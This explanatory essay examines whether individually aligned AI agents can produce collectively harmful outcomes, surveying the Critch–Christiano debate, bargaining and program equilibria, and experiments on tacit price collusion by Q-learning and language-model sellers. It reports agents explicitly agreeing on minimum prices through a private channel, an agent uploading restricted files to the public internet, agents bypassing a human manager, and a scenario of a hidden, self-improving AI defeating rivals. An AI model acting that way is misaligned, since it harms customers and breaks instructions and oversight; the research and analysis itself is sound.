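Before writing the production web story, Critch explained why aligning each system with its owner might not be enough. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies situations by the number of people and then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one person gives a task to one system, and in multi/multi delegation, many people give tasks to many systems. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough for a system to treat it that way. Most technical research on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with the single/single case.

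Critch and Krueger expect that case to be short-lived for any powerful system. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals have reasons to develop the same capabilities. Even if the single/single problem is solved, so that an owner can understand an agent, instruct it and shut it down, the agent may meet an equally obedient one whose owner wants something incompatible. The solution doesn't cover how the two agents should deal with each other.

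How dangerous this is depends on whether people can manage it without new technical work. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and to the internet's protocols, which a community with no formal hierarchy agreed on. Pessimists can point to the flash crash of 2010 and to the First World War, in which armies had machine guns and mustard gas but used tactics that had not adapted to these weapons. Critch and Krueger don't predict which side is right, but they recommend preparing for the multi/multi case because preparation could prevent the outcome pessimists expect.

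Critch and Krueger, however, define alignment as making a system behave in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and they count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system. A group of agents can therefore be misaligned with humanity even if each serves its owner. In one of their scenarios, one team deploys a system that lacks a key ability, and another team publishes an algorithm that the system finds and uses to gain that ability. The system becomes unstoppable, and no one has made sure that people can survive it. Critch and Krueger would call the result misaligned and trace it to the two teams' failure to coordinate, so for them the two descriptions are compatible.

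### A target fixed in advance

Großmann believes that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, but he also gives a good argument for using the word "misaligned" carefully. He separates two meanings: that a system departs from a specified target, and that it leads to harm.

Harm is hard to use as a test of misalignment because nobody can observe a user's intentions directly. "What the user wanted" may mean the instruction, the broader goal behind it, the consequences the user expected, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Someone who chooses among these after seeing the result can describe almost any harm as unintended. No evidence could then count against the claim that a harmful system was misaligned.

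Suppose a shopkeeper's agent starts a price war, and the shopkeeper later says she had wanted to avoid one. There must be some evidence that she had this wish before the prices fell, though she need not have written it down.

Großmann compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. A test based on outcomes also needs a cutoff date, after which harm no longer counts. In his example of an AI system that invents the Transformer, it is unclear how long after the invention harm could occur and still make the system misaligned.

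Fixing the target in advance also has problems, because people disagree about values and their values change. Großmann points out that AI systems may help to change them. A target that suited everyone at release may suit few people later, but this is a reason to revise it openly and apply the new one from then on.

The argument also rules out only judgments made in hindsight, so a group can still be judged against a target set in advance. For example, a regulator could announce before any agents start trading that prices across a market should stay close to the competitive level. The claim that the group missed this target would then be as testable as any claim about a single agent.

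### Aligned to whom

In the earlier example of the two sellers, their agents settled on the high price over many rounds. Each owner wants profit and earns 10 a round instead of 6, so each agent is aligned with its owner. Customers pay more, but the agents are misaligned only if society is the reference point.

Even a claim that the agents are misaligned with society is incomplete unless it specifies whose gains and losses count, and how much. Compared with the low price, the high price gains the sellers 8 in total. Suppose the customers lose 11, because some pay more and others stop buying. If everyone's gains and losses count equally, society loses 3. If only the customers count, the loss is 11.

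Taking society as the reference point also makes "misalignment" less useful for describing groups, because the word would also apply to a monopolist's pricing agent with no other agent involved. Anyone who claims that a group can fail although its members are aligned needs to judge both by the same standard, or say clearly that the standard has changed.

Shah and colleagues instead use the developer's intent as the reference point. If a developer forbids price-fixing and a seller tells an agent to do it anyway, that is misuse. But a seller who asked only for profit has not asked for harm, and the agents may have done nothing the developer forbade.

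By Shah and colleagues' test, the case is not structural either, because changing one system would be enough to end the harm. If someone retrained seller A's agent always to charge the low price, seller B would earn 2 by staying high and 6 by following, so B's price would fall too. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, so a case that fits none of them doesn't contradict their classification. Incentives still matter here, because seller A would soon earn 6 a round instead of 10 and would have a reason to go back to the old agent.

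### What the label decides

Critics of the narrow meaning can reply that the label influences who has to act and what developers test before release. The DeepMind plan by Rohin Shah and colleagues leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply. That is reasonable for a technical plan, but it means that relabelling a harm from "misalignment" to "structural risk" removes it from what the developer plans to address. Shah observed in a comment on the 2023 forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" can imply blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company whose agents harmed outsiders would therefore have a reason to prefer "structural".

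OpenAI has since tied reporting procedures to the term "misalignment". In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has set no fixed timetable for complex ones.

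The two sellers' agents would probably not qualify, because they did what their owners asked. But the definition covers some failures in groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of agents that had to complete a workbook using only local files. They struggled to share the files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. Working in a group gave the agent a reason to do this, but the upload also broke an instruction, so the agent was misaligned in the ordinary sense. The article explains alignment as making sure that a system does "what is best for humans". By that standard, the sellers' pricing agents might also need to be reported.

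Defenders of the narrow meaning answer that mislabeling the problem leads people to choose the wrong remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that ignoring structure would leave policy with "too limited a set of solutions". If officials treat high prices as a fault in the models, they may ask developers to train more restrained agents, which sellers have a reason to avoid. A rule that binds every seller, such as competition law, changes the incentives for all of them. Großmann has a similar worry about alignment research in general, fearing that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay work on making institutions more resilient.

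This answer is persuasive for markets but doesn't hold for every coordination failure. The two driving models that blocked an ambulance had learned opposite conventions, and retraining one of them on the other's rule would probably have solved the problem. The narrow meaning also doesn't excuse developers from testing groups of agents. Drug regulators ask how a new medicine interacts with others without assuming that any is defective, and developers could ask the same about agents. The two kinds of remedy can also support each other. Shah and colleagues note that better techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would let governments hold models to loosely worded rules.

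### Which disagreements are only about words

Some of the dispute disappears once people name the target. In the advertising example, both sides can agree that each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off, and that together they bypass her. One side will say the pair is misaligned with the firm, and the other that the shared budget created a coordination failure. Both would predict the same behaviour and could recommend separate budgets.

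People who call these harms coordination failures may still disagree with people who call them misalignment about whether changing one agent would remove the harm. Experimenters can often find out by replacing that agent and running the interaction again. It is harder to learn whether its owner would keep the replacement after losing money, because simulated owners have nothing at stake. The optimists and pessimists Critch and Krueger describe also have a substantive disagreement about whether people will agree on common rules before fast-moving agents do serious damage.

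However they define misalignment, developers must still decide how far an agent should serve its owner when doing so harms others. A model asked to help a seller raise prices could comply, refuse, warn the seller or take the customers' losses into account.

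## The view that well-aligned agents would avoid these outcomes

Some researchers think a collective disaster usually shows a fault in the agents themselves. If every principal would have given something up to avoid the outcome, then an agent that understood this and served its principal well would have tried to prevent it. In 2021, Paul Christiano argued along these lines in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the post in which Critch told the production web story.

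### Christiano's reply to Critch

Christiano uses "alignment" in a modest sense. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called an AI system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. An agent that tries and fails can still be aligned in this sense, but one that knows of something much better for its principal and ignores it is not. Christiano thought the production web was full of misaligned agents. They could do better for their principals, he wrote, and "they are aware of that fact, but they don't care". He considered the story risky "precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned".

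Christiano's main argument is that competition doesn't determine how the companies' wealth is used. It may force every company, including an aligned one, to automate, trade and reinvest as fast as it can. But the owners of an aligned company could still tell it to spend the proceeds on food and clean water, and if these ran short, its agents would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories. He asked Critch which decision an aligned chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting people.

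Critch answered with the example of the executive whose board tells it to consult less often. Christiano said that executive was also misaligned. He described keeping a board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

They also disagreed about whether alignment is all or nothing. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and thinks it unsafe to round "almost aligned" up to "aligned", because 1 to the power of a million is still 1, while 0.9999 to the same power is practically zero. The comparison is alarming if a million decisions all have to go right and nobody can correct a mistake. It matters much less if agents notice and repair their errors, as an agent trying to help would.

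Christiano accepted that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining", so his view requires agents that are capable as well as aligned. Another commenter imagined a war in which both sides' military agents are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. The agents persuade their leaders in good faith to make hair-trigger threats, and the war then moves too fast to stop. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that any AI powerful enough to be trusted with the weapons in such a war should be able to forecast the danger and warn about it. The commenter was less sure that leaders would judge this ability correctly, since they might assume that a system that excels at other tasks is also good at war.

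### From a warning to a binding agreement

The easiest step for an agent that sees where a race is heading is to warn its principal. It can also propose a way out and approach the other side's agent. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the exchange, suggested that if people could align individual agents, they could leave much of the work on cooperation to those agents. Agents that were bad at cooperating would have a reason to change themselves, as long as they thought others might do the same.

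The agents could then bargain. The two fishing boats earn 6 each if both take the large catch and 10 each if both take the small one, so agreeing on the small catch gives them 8 more in total to share. If the boats can pay each other, any split that leaves each with more than 6 is better for both than no deal. But each agent may exaggerate what it could earn without a deal. If both hold out for 11, they are demanding 22 when only 20 is available. More capable agents might be better at detecting bluffs, but also at bluffing.

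Even after both boats agree to take the small catch, either can earn 15 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Suppose each owner leaves a deposit of 6 with the harbour authority and loses it if their boat takes the large catch. If the other boat keeps the agreement, cheating now earns 9, while the small catch earns 10. If the other boat cheats, cheating too earns 0, while the small catch earns 2. The small catch is therefore better either way, as it would be with any deposit above 5. This works only if the authority can see the catches and the owners let their agents put money at risk.

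Agents that can inspect each other may not need the authority. Suppose each owner submits a program that reads the other owner's program before choosing a catch. A "matcher" program takes the small catch if the other program's code is identical to its own and the large catch otherwise. The table shows what the boats earn in a single round, with A's earnings first.

| | B: always small | B: always large | B: matcher |
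|---|---|---|---|
| **A: always small** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 | 2, 15 |
| **A: always large** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| **A: matcher** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 |

Two matchers earn 10 each. If either owner switches to any other program, the other boat's matcher takes the large catch, and the owner who switched can earn at most 6. Two matchers are therefore a Nash equilibrium even though the boats meet only once, which game theorists call a program equilibrium. Two programs that always take the large catch are also an equilibrium, so inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Against the programs in the table, a matcher never earns less than a program that always takes the large catch, so an owner risks little by trying a matcher.

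The matcher is fragile because two matchers that differ by a single space would both take the large catch. A more flexible program could run the other program and copy its choice, but two of these would run each other forever. The program can avoid this by taking the small catch outright 5% of the time and running and copying the other program the rest of the time. The chain of simulations then eventually ends in a small catch, which each program in the chain copies, so two such programs always cooperate. A program that always took the large catch against one of them would earn 15 in 5% of cases and 6 otherwise, for an average of 6.45, well below 10.

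Real agents are harder to inspect than short programs, because a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Another agent would have to rely on tests or on proof that both run the same model. It would also need to know that the model it inspected is the one that will act, and that no secret instructions were added afterwards. Simpler agreements may still be possible, since Claude agents with conflicting instructions have sometimes negotiated truces.

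### Principals who profit from the harm

The same programs would let two sellers hold the high price in a single round, which ordinary pricing agents could not do. Anything that helps principals escape a bad outcome can also help them reach an agreement that harms someone else. Christiano's argument covers harms that the principals want to avoid. But a cartel member wants the high price, so an agent that merely tries to do what its principal wants has no reason to object.

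One reply is that customers can have agents too. In the earlier example, the high price gained the sellers 8 in total and cost the customers 11. The customers' agents could offer the sellers 9 to keep the price low, and both groups would be better off than under the high price. However, each customer would rather let the others pay, and sellers would have a reason to threaten high prices to collect the money.

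The better reply is that alignment should include duties to people other than the principal. A law-following agent treats the law as a limit on what it will do for anyone. It would refuse to fix prices just as it would refuse to forge an invoice, even if its principal insisted. People already expect this of human employees, who generally can't excuse a crime by saying their employer ordered it. Other agents could also rely more on contracts with a law-following agent.

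Requiring agents to obey the law has an advantage over the "holistic alignment" of Carichon and colleagues, which makes each agent responsible for the results of the whole group. Someone can check whether an agent obeys the law without knowing the group's results, so the claim that law-following agents avoid collective harm can be tested.

This view is probably false for some harms, because the law permits many of them. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between rivals, and two agents that separately learn to keep prices high may never make one. To prevent this, agents would also have to give a lot of weight to outsiders' interests. If seller A's agent valued everyone else's gains and losses at half as much as its owner's, it would count A's gain of 4 in full, B's gain of 4 as 2 and the customers' loss of 11 as 5.5, so it would still favour the high price. At 60%, the gains would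 count as 6.4 and the losses as 6.6, so it would narrowly reject the high price. Most sellers would probably prefer an agent that worked only for them.

### Knowing about a trap and getting out of it

The agents running the two advertising campaigns each expected to do better if both waited for the manager, but neither could bring that about alone. Critch's boards are in the same position, because each wishes all of them would slow down. An honest executive who explains this to its board is telling the board what it already knows. Critch called the outcome a bargaining failure and said he had meant the story to be read that way.

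Conditional commitments are the natural answer. A company doesn't have to slow down first if it can sign an agreement that takes effect only when all its competitors have signed. If one refuses, the agreement never takes effect, and the others have lost little by signing. Shulman thought governments could do something similar for the most dangerous races. The leading powers are few enough to bargain with each other and strong enough to control the companies within their borders, and honest AI advisers would warn national leaders that they would die along with everyone else. He expected governments to treat the threat more like nuclear war than like climate change.

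Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was more worried, and saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would compete this century by gradually giving up control over their technology until humanity died out. He saw at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

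Agreements become harder to keep as more parties gain dangerous AI. If each party independently has a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that nobody cheats is about 90% with 10 parties and 37% with 100. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how a single cheater's highly capable AI could hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and improve itself until it could defeat everyone else. The post compares this to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which whoever abandons restraint first probably wins.

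The agents in that scenario might be perfectly aligned, since a principal who expects to win may not see the result as a disaster. An authority also can't penalize violators it can't detect. Shulman acknowledged part of this problem when he said his argument could fail if small firms or countries matched the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

Obeying the law can also prevent an agreement. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one reason boards might fail to bargain, because a pact between competitors to produce less can look like a cartel. Law-following agents would have to refuse such a pact unless a government allowed it. A government could make an exception for agreements about safety, but someone would have to decide which agreements qualify.

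### The cost of restraint

Even without a trap of this kind, restrained agents might slowly lose business to less scrupulous ones. Christiano answers that serving human values costs very little. In his example, people save 99% of their income on average, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest. He said that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of the wealth will have fallen by about half. In the simplest model, where wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, it falls by about 31%. Either way, the person ends up thousands of times richer. A small part of such an economy could keep people safe and comfortable.

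Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny but thought ignoring their values could bring a real advantage early on. He imagined a group within one country that puts efficiency above everything else. The group makes its country more productive, and a rival country copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to make leaders intervene, but the steps add up. Christiano asked why the ruthless group would outcompete people who care about human welfare but also invest for the future, and he wasn't satisfied with the answers. The savings example is a good reply if restraint means spending a little on people. It applies less well to an agent that refuses profitable but harmful deals, since such deals could make up a large part of some businesses.

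People who share Christiano's view can accept that competition does harm and still attribute that harm to misaligned agents. Shulman thought competitive pressure would be the main reason people gave badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. On this account, the best response is to make well-aligned agents cheaper and just as useful. Christiano did not expect the market to do this on its own, because many buyers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seemed to do a good job and passed its audits.

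### Where the three views part

The three views make different predictions about what researchers should find. The table states each in its simplest form.

| | The group can be misaligned | It is a coordination failure | The agents are at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can serious harm arise when every agent follows instructions?** | Yes, because alignment doesn't compose | Yes, if the incentives are bad | Yes, but agents that served their principals' real aims would avoid most harm that the principals don't want |
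| **Do groups behave worse than their members?** | They can, so someone has to test the group | It depends on the rules and payoffs | Mostly when interaction exposes a weakness that the members already had |
| **Would better agents remove the problem?** | Not reliably | Not while the incentives stay the same | Mostly, if "better" includes being able to bargain and make commitments |

An experiment in which agents obey their prompts and still cause harm is evidence against the third view only if the prompts captured what the principals wanted. Finding that a group behaves worse than a single agent isn't conclusive either, because the group may have faced incentives to misbehave that the single agent didn't. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the single agent under the same incentives.

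Experimenters can more easily test whether better agents remove the problem. They can replace the agents, and they can also let the original agents talk, sign binding agreements or inspect one another, then see whether the harm shrinks. If principals stop harming each other but outsiders do worse, the agents have become better at serving their principals, and the remaining dispute is about what the agents owe everyone else.

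## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Pricing is a good place to test whether harm can arise when every agent follows its instructions, because the instruction is usually simple (earn as much as possible) and researchers can compare the result with the competitive price. In the single round described earlier, both sellers' agents charge the low price. If the sellers compete over many rounds, the high price can survive even if the agents never communicate.

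### How retaliation can hold a price up

Suppose the two sellers set prices every week, with no known final week. Each values a profit next week at d times the same profit this week, where d is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient seller. Both start with the high price. If either undercuts the other, both charge the low price from the next week on.

A seller that keeps to the high price earns 10 every week. In today's terms this is worth

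10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d).

A seller that undercuts earns 15 in the first week and 6 in every later week, which is worth

15 + 6d + 6d² + … = 15 + 6d/(1 − d).

The high price holds if 10/(1 − d) is at least 15 + 6d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9d, so d must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. With d = 0.9, staying high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 69. With d = 0.5, staying high is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21, so the high price does not hold.

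The threat is credible because two low prices are a Nash equilibrium of the single round, so neither seller gains by ending the price war alone. Economists call the result tacit collusion, which the parties sustain by reacting to each other, without communication or an agreement. A price higher than competition would produce is called supracompetitive.

The punishment does not have to last forever. An undercutter gains 5 in the first week and loses 4 in each week of the price war. A one-week war does not deter it, but a two-week war does if 4d + 4d² is at least 5, which requires a d of at least about 0.72. Slow detection makes the high price harder to sustain. If the other seller takes two weeks to notice, the undercutter earns 15 twice before the war starts, and the lowest d that supports the high price under permanent punishment rises from 0.56 to about 0.75.

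Charging the low price every week is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. So the algebra shows that high prices are possible, but not that sellers will reach them. Human cartels usually reach them by meeting and talking. It was long unclear whether programs could do so by trial and error.

### Programs that learn to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, the method of learning from rewards that can fail to settle when several agents use it at once. A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, with a row for each situation and a column for each price. A score estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After every round the program updates one score:

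new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + d × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest round changes the score. Suppose α is 0.15, d is 0.95, the old score is 180, the program has just earned 10, and the best score in the next situation is 190. The new score is then about 181.6. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to test it, and does this less often over time. The procedure includes no instructions about rivals, retaliation or cooperation.

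Calvano and colleagues had two such programs sell similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit, was about 1.92. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it kept a score for each price in each of 225 possible situations, or 3,375 scores in all. The researchers ran the main experiment 1,000 times, each time until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row.

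On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the two programs averaged 85%. Other learning rates and amounts of experimentation gave between 70% and 90%. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Unequal costs and random swings in demand lowered it only moderately.

High profits alone don't prove that the programs retaliate against price cuts, so the researchers took trained pairs and forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to the old level, mostly within five to seven rounds. In pairs that had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. Undercutting left the first program worse off in more than 95% of cases. Permanent punishment never appeared, which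 the researchers explain by noting that every random experiment would have trapped both programs in a long price war.

Prices were lower when the experiments removed the conditions that retaliation needs. Programs with no memory of past prices can't respond to a cut, and they learned to price almost competitively. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. At d = 0.35, just below the level at which permanent punishment could support the monopoly price in this market, the profit gain was only 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for most of that. These lower prices are better evidence of tacit collusion than the high prices themselves, because making retaliation impossible should not lower the prices of programs that had simply learned badly.

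The main weakness of the experiment is its timescale. At one typical setting, the programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices started to rise much earlier, but few firms would let software experiment at random with real customers for so long.

The result also depends on the learning method. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested all 28 pairings of seven other standard methods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. One method, paired with itself, kept the price close to the ceiling. The comparison with Calvano and colleagues' market is not exact, because identical products give sellers a stronger incentive to undercut each other, but the results show that learning programs don't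 settle on high prices as a rule.

### High prices by mistake

Some pricing software produces high prices without any retaliation, because it wrongly estimates how customers respond to price. Many firms estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that looks most profitable. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analyse what happens if all sellers do this without accounting for their rivals' prices.

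Suppose two sellers each have weekly sales of 100 − 10 × their own price + 4 × their rival's price, and the goods cost nothing to make. If only one seller raises its price by 1, it loses 10 sales. If both do, each loses 6. When the two prices have always moved together, software that ignores the rival's price will estimate a loss of 6 and calculate that the most profitable price is 8.33. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge the same price, while the competitive price is 6.25.

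In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers' prices come to move together without coordination. Each seller begins with a period of independent random prices. If both sellers' early prices were too low on average, for instance, both programs soon raise them. Because the prices rise together, the sales records make customers look less sensitive to price than they are, so both programs raise prices further. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages lead to prices above the competitive level. Baek and colleagues also simulated the Greater Boston rental market, using demand estimates from real data, and found high rents there too.

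Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that sellers would keep ignoring their rivals' prices. In their model, sellers add random variation to their own prices. If the variation fades, prices differ from run to run and may end up near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or in between. If it continues at full strength, prices settle at the competitive level even though every seller ignores its rivals. A seller that tracks its rivals' prices earns more than one that doesn't, and a market where every seller tracks them becomes competitive.

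The two papers are compatible, since Baek and colleagues' sellers experiment once and then stop. Their predictions about real firms differ. Constant experimentation and collecting rivals' prices both cost money, so some firms may well keep the worse software. But a firm that discovers the flaw has a reason to fix it. In the example, each seller takes in about 417 a week at a price of 8.33, and one that cut its price to 6.67 would take in about 444 if its rival's price stayed the same.

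Whether high prices come from retaliation or from error matters for the dispute over alignment, because only the error case supports people who believe that bad group outcomes come from faulty agents. The software in Baek and colleagues' model misses an opportunity that a better program would take. Its owner still ends up richer than under competition, because the rival's software has the same fault. Calvano and colleagues' programs, which retaliated, ended up serving their owners almost as well as they could, given what the rival program did. The average program could have gained only about 0.2% by switching to a better strategy.

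### Margins at German petrol stations

Field evidence is harder to get because firms seldom reveal what their pricing software does. The best-known study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), used data on German petrol stations. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

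This pattern counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the software just helps a station judge its own customers better. If that were true, a station that adopted it alone would also have gained. The pattern also suggests that the harm comes from interaction, since one program by itself made no difference.

But the margins can't show how the programs interacted. They would rise if both programs had learned to retaliate, and also if both ignored the other station and made the error that Baek and colleagues describe. They also don't show whether the owners had only asked for profit or had chosen the software because it would avoid price wars. Stations decide for themselves whether to adopt the software, so researchers have to separate its effect from whatever else made two neighbours adopt it.

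Lee mentions other field studies with similar results. Musolff found that automated sellers on Amazon change their prices in patterns consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some can reprice faster than others. Lee calls the evidence from real markets substantial, while Wu and Zeevi call it sparse. Both cite the petrol station study and Musolff's, so they disagree mainly about how much a few markets can prove.

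### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the timescale problem because they already have general business knowledge and need no training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. In each round, an agent saw its own costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It was not told how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

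Fish and colleagues gave both agents the same main instruction, to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run, and added one of two endings. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not do anything that would "undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Neither ending mentioned cooperation or price wars. They ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds each time.

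Both endings led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to nearly the full monopoly profit. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When asked, the agents with the first ending correctly answered that lower prices sell more. The wording changed what they focused on, and few sellers would guess that such a small edit affects what their customers pay.

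The agents' notes suggested that a wish to avoid price wars was a reason. Of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first ending. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished games, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the notes can't explain both the rise and the fall, so the content of the plans must have affected the price.

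The effect is real but amounts to less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Most plans never mention a price war, and the experiment changed only one sentence in one round, so it probably doesn't capture everything that keeps prices up. The evidence that the agents actually retaliate is weaker than for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues estimated retaliation from ordinary play and found that when one agent cut its price by 1, the other cut its own by about 0.10 in the next round under the first ending and 0.02 under the second. Such a weak response would hardly deter a seller that calculated its profits exactly. The agents may avoid undercutting because they expect a price war that their opponent would not start.

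Another test fits poorly with the theory. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. But the instruction didn't say how much more the agents should value earlier profit. In the two-seller game, a seller with d = 0.9 also prefers earlier profit and still does best by keeping the high price.

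GPT-4 is an old model, so in February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.2, using the first ending. The average price was 1.79. The newer agents captured somewhat less of the monopoly profit than the old ones had, but they still charged far more than the competitive price.

### Talking in private and matching in public

Real agents may also be able to communicate with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

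This is a cartel in the ordinary sense, with an agreement that a court could read. Nobody had asked the agents to form one, and they could have ignored the channel or used it for something else. The result shows how easily agents with an ordinary commercial goal can make an arrangement that human sellers know is forbidden.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't establish it. Sellers of the same product also end up with identical prices under fierce competition, because nobody buys from the more expensive one. To tell collusion from competition, we would need to know how far the shared price was above the wholesale price, and Anthropic's short account doesn't include price levels or the number of games. Fish and colleagues'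 experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that can't talk to each other than Anthropic's game, which is more useful as a warning about agents that can.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up products rather than raising prices together. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), which Lee describes, two GPT agents sold two products, and each had lower costs for a different one. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

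### How easily the high price breaks down

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. Real competitors buy different software, have different data and differ in how long they will wait for profits. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these conditions one at a time, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by prompting it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

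| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
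| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first rows fit the algebra of the repeated game. If seller A has a d of 0.9 and seller B a d of 0.5, B does better by undercutting, so the high price fails even though A is patient. Unequal data has a similar effect to the delay in noticing a price cut, because an agent that can't see what its rival charged can't time its retaliation. In both cases, though, prices stayed somewhat above the competitive level, while the simple theory predicts that they fall all the way to it.

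A language model also struggled to collude with Q-learning programs. It set high prices to try to establish cooperation, but the programs did not respond, and they did not reach stable collusion within 1,000 rounds. By contrast, two language models of different sizes reached almost the same price as two equal ones, though more slowly. The larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one followed. A difference in ability can thus make coordination easier by determining which model leads.

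Three agents pushed prices further above the competitive level than two did, although they took longer to get there. Part of the increase may come from the baseline, since the competitive price normally falls when a seller joins. With four agents the price rise halved, and with five it nearly vanished. The decline was more gradual for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, and four programs competing together still made 56% of the possible extra profit.

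Keppo and colleagues therefore have good evidence that laboratory results with two identical agents overstate the danger in varied markets. Their evidence is less reassuring for markets where many sellers rent the same tool from one supplier and use the same prompt and data feed, because those sellers resemble the two patient agents in the second row.

### Markets with models from several companies

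Two studies from October 2026 mix the sellers' models more thoroughly and find that variety doesn't always help customers. Lee placed four sellers in the same kind of market and ran each on the cheapest Claude, Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek model. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one combination had all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, with no communication between sellers.

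When all four sellers were copies of the same model, their share of the possible extra profit depended almost entirely on the model. Claude sellers made 79% of it, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers made none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, which hurt both the sellers and the customers.

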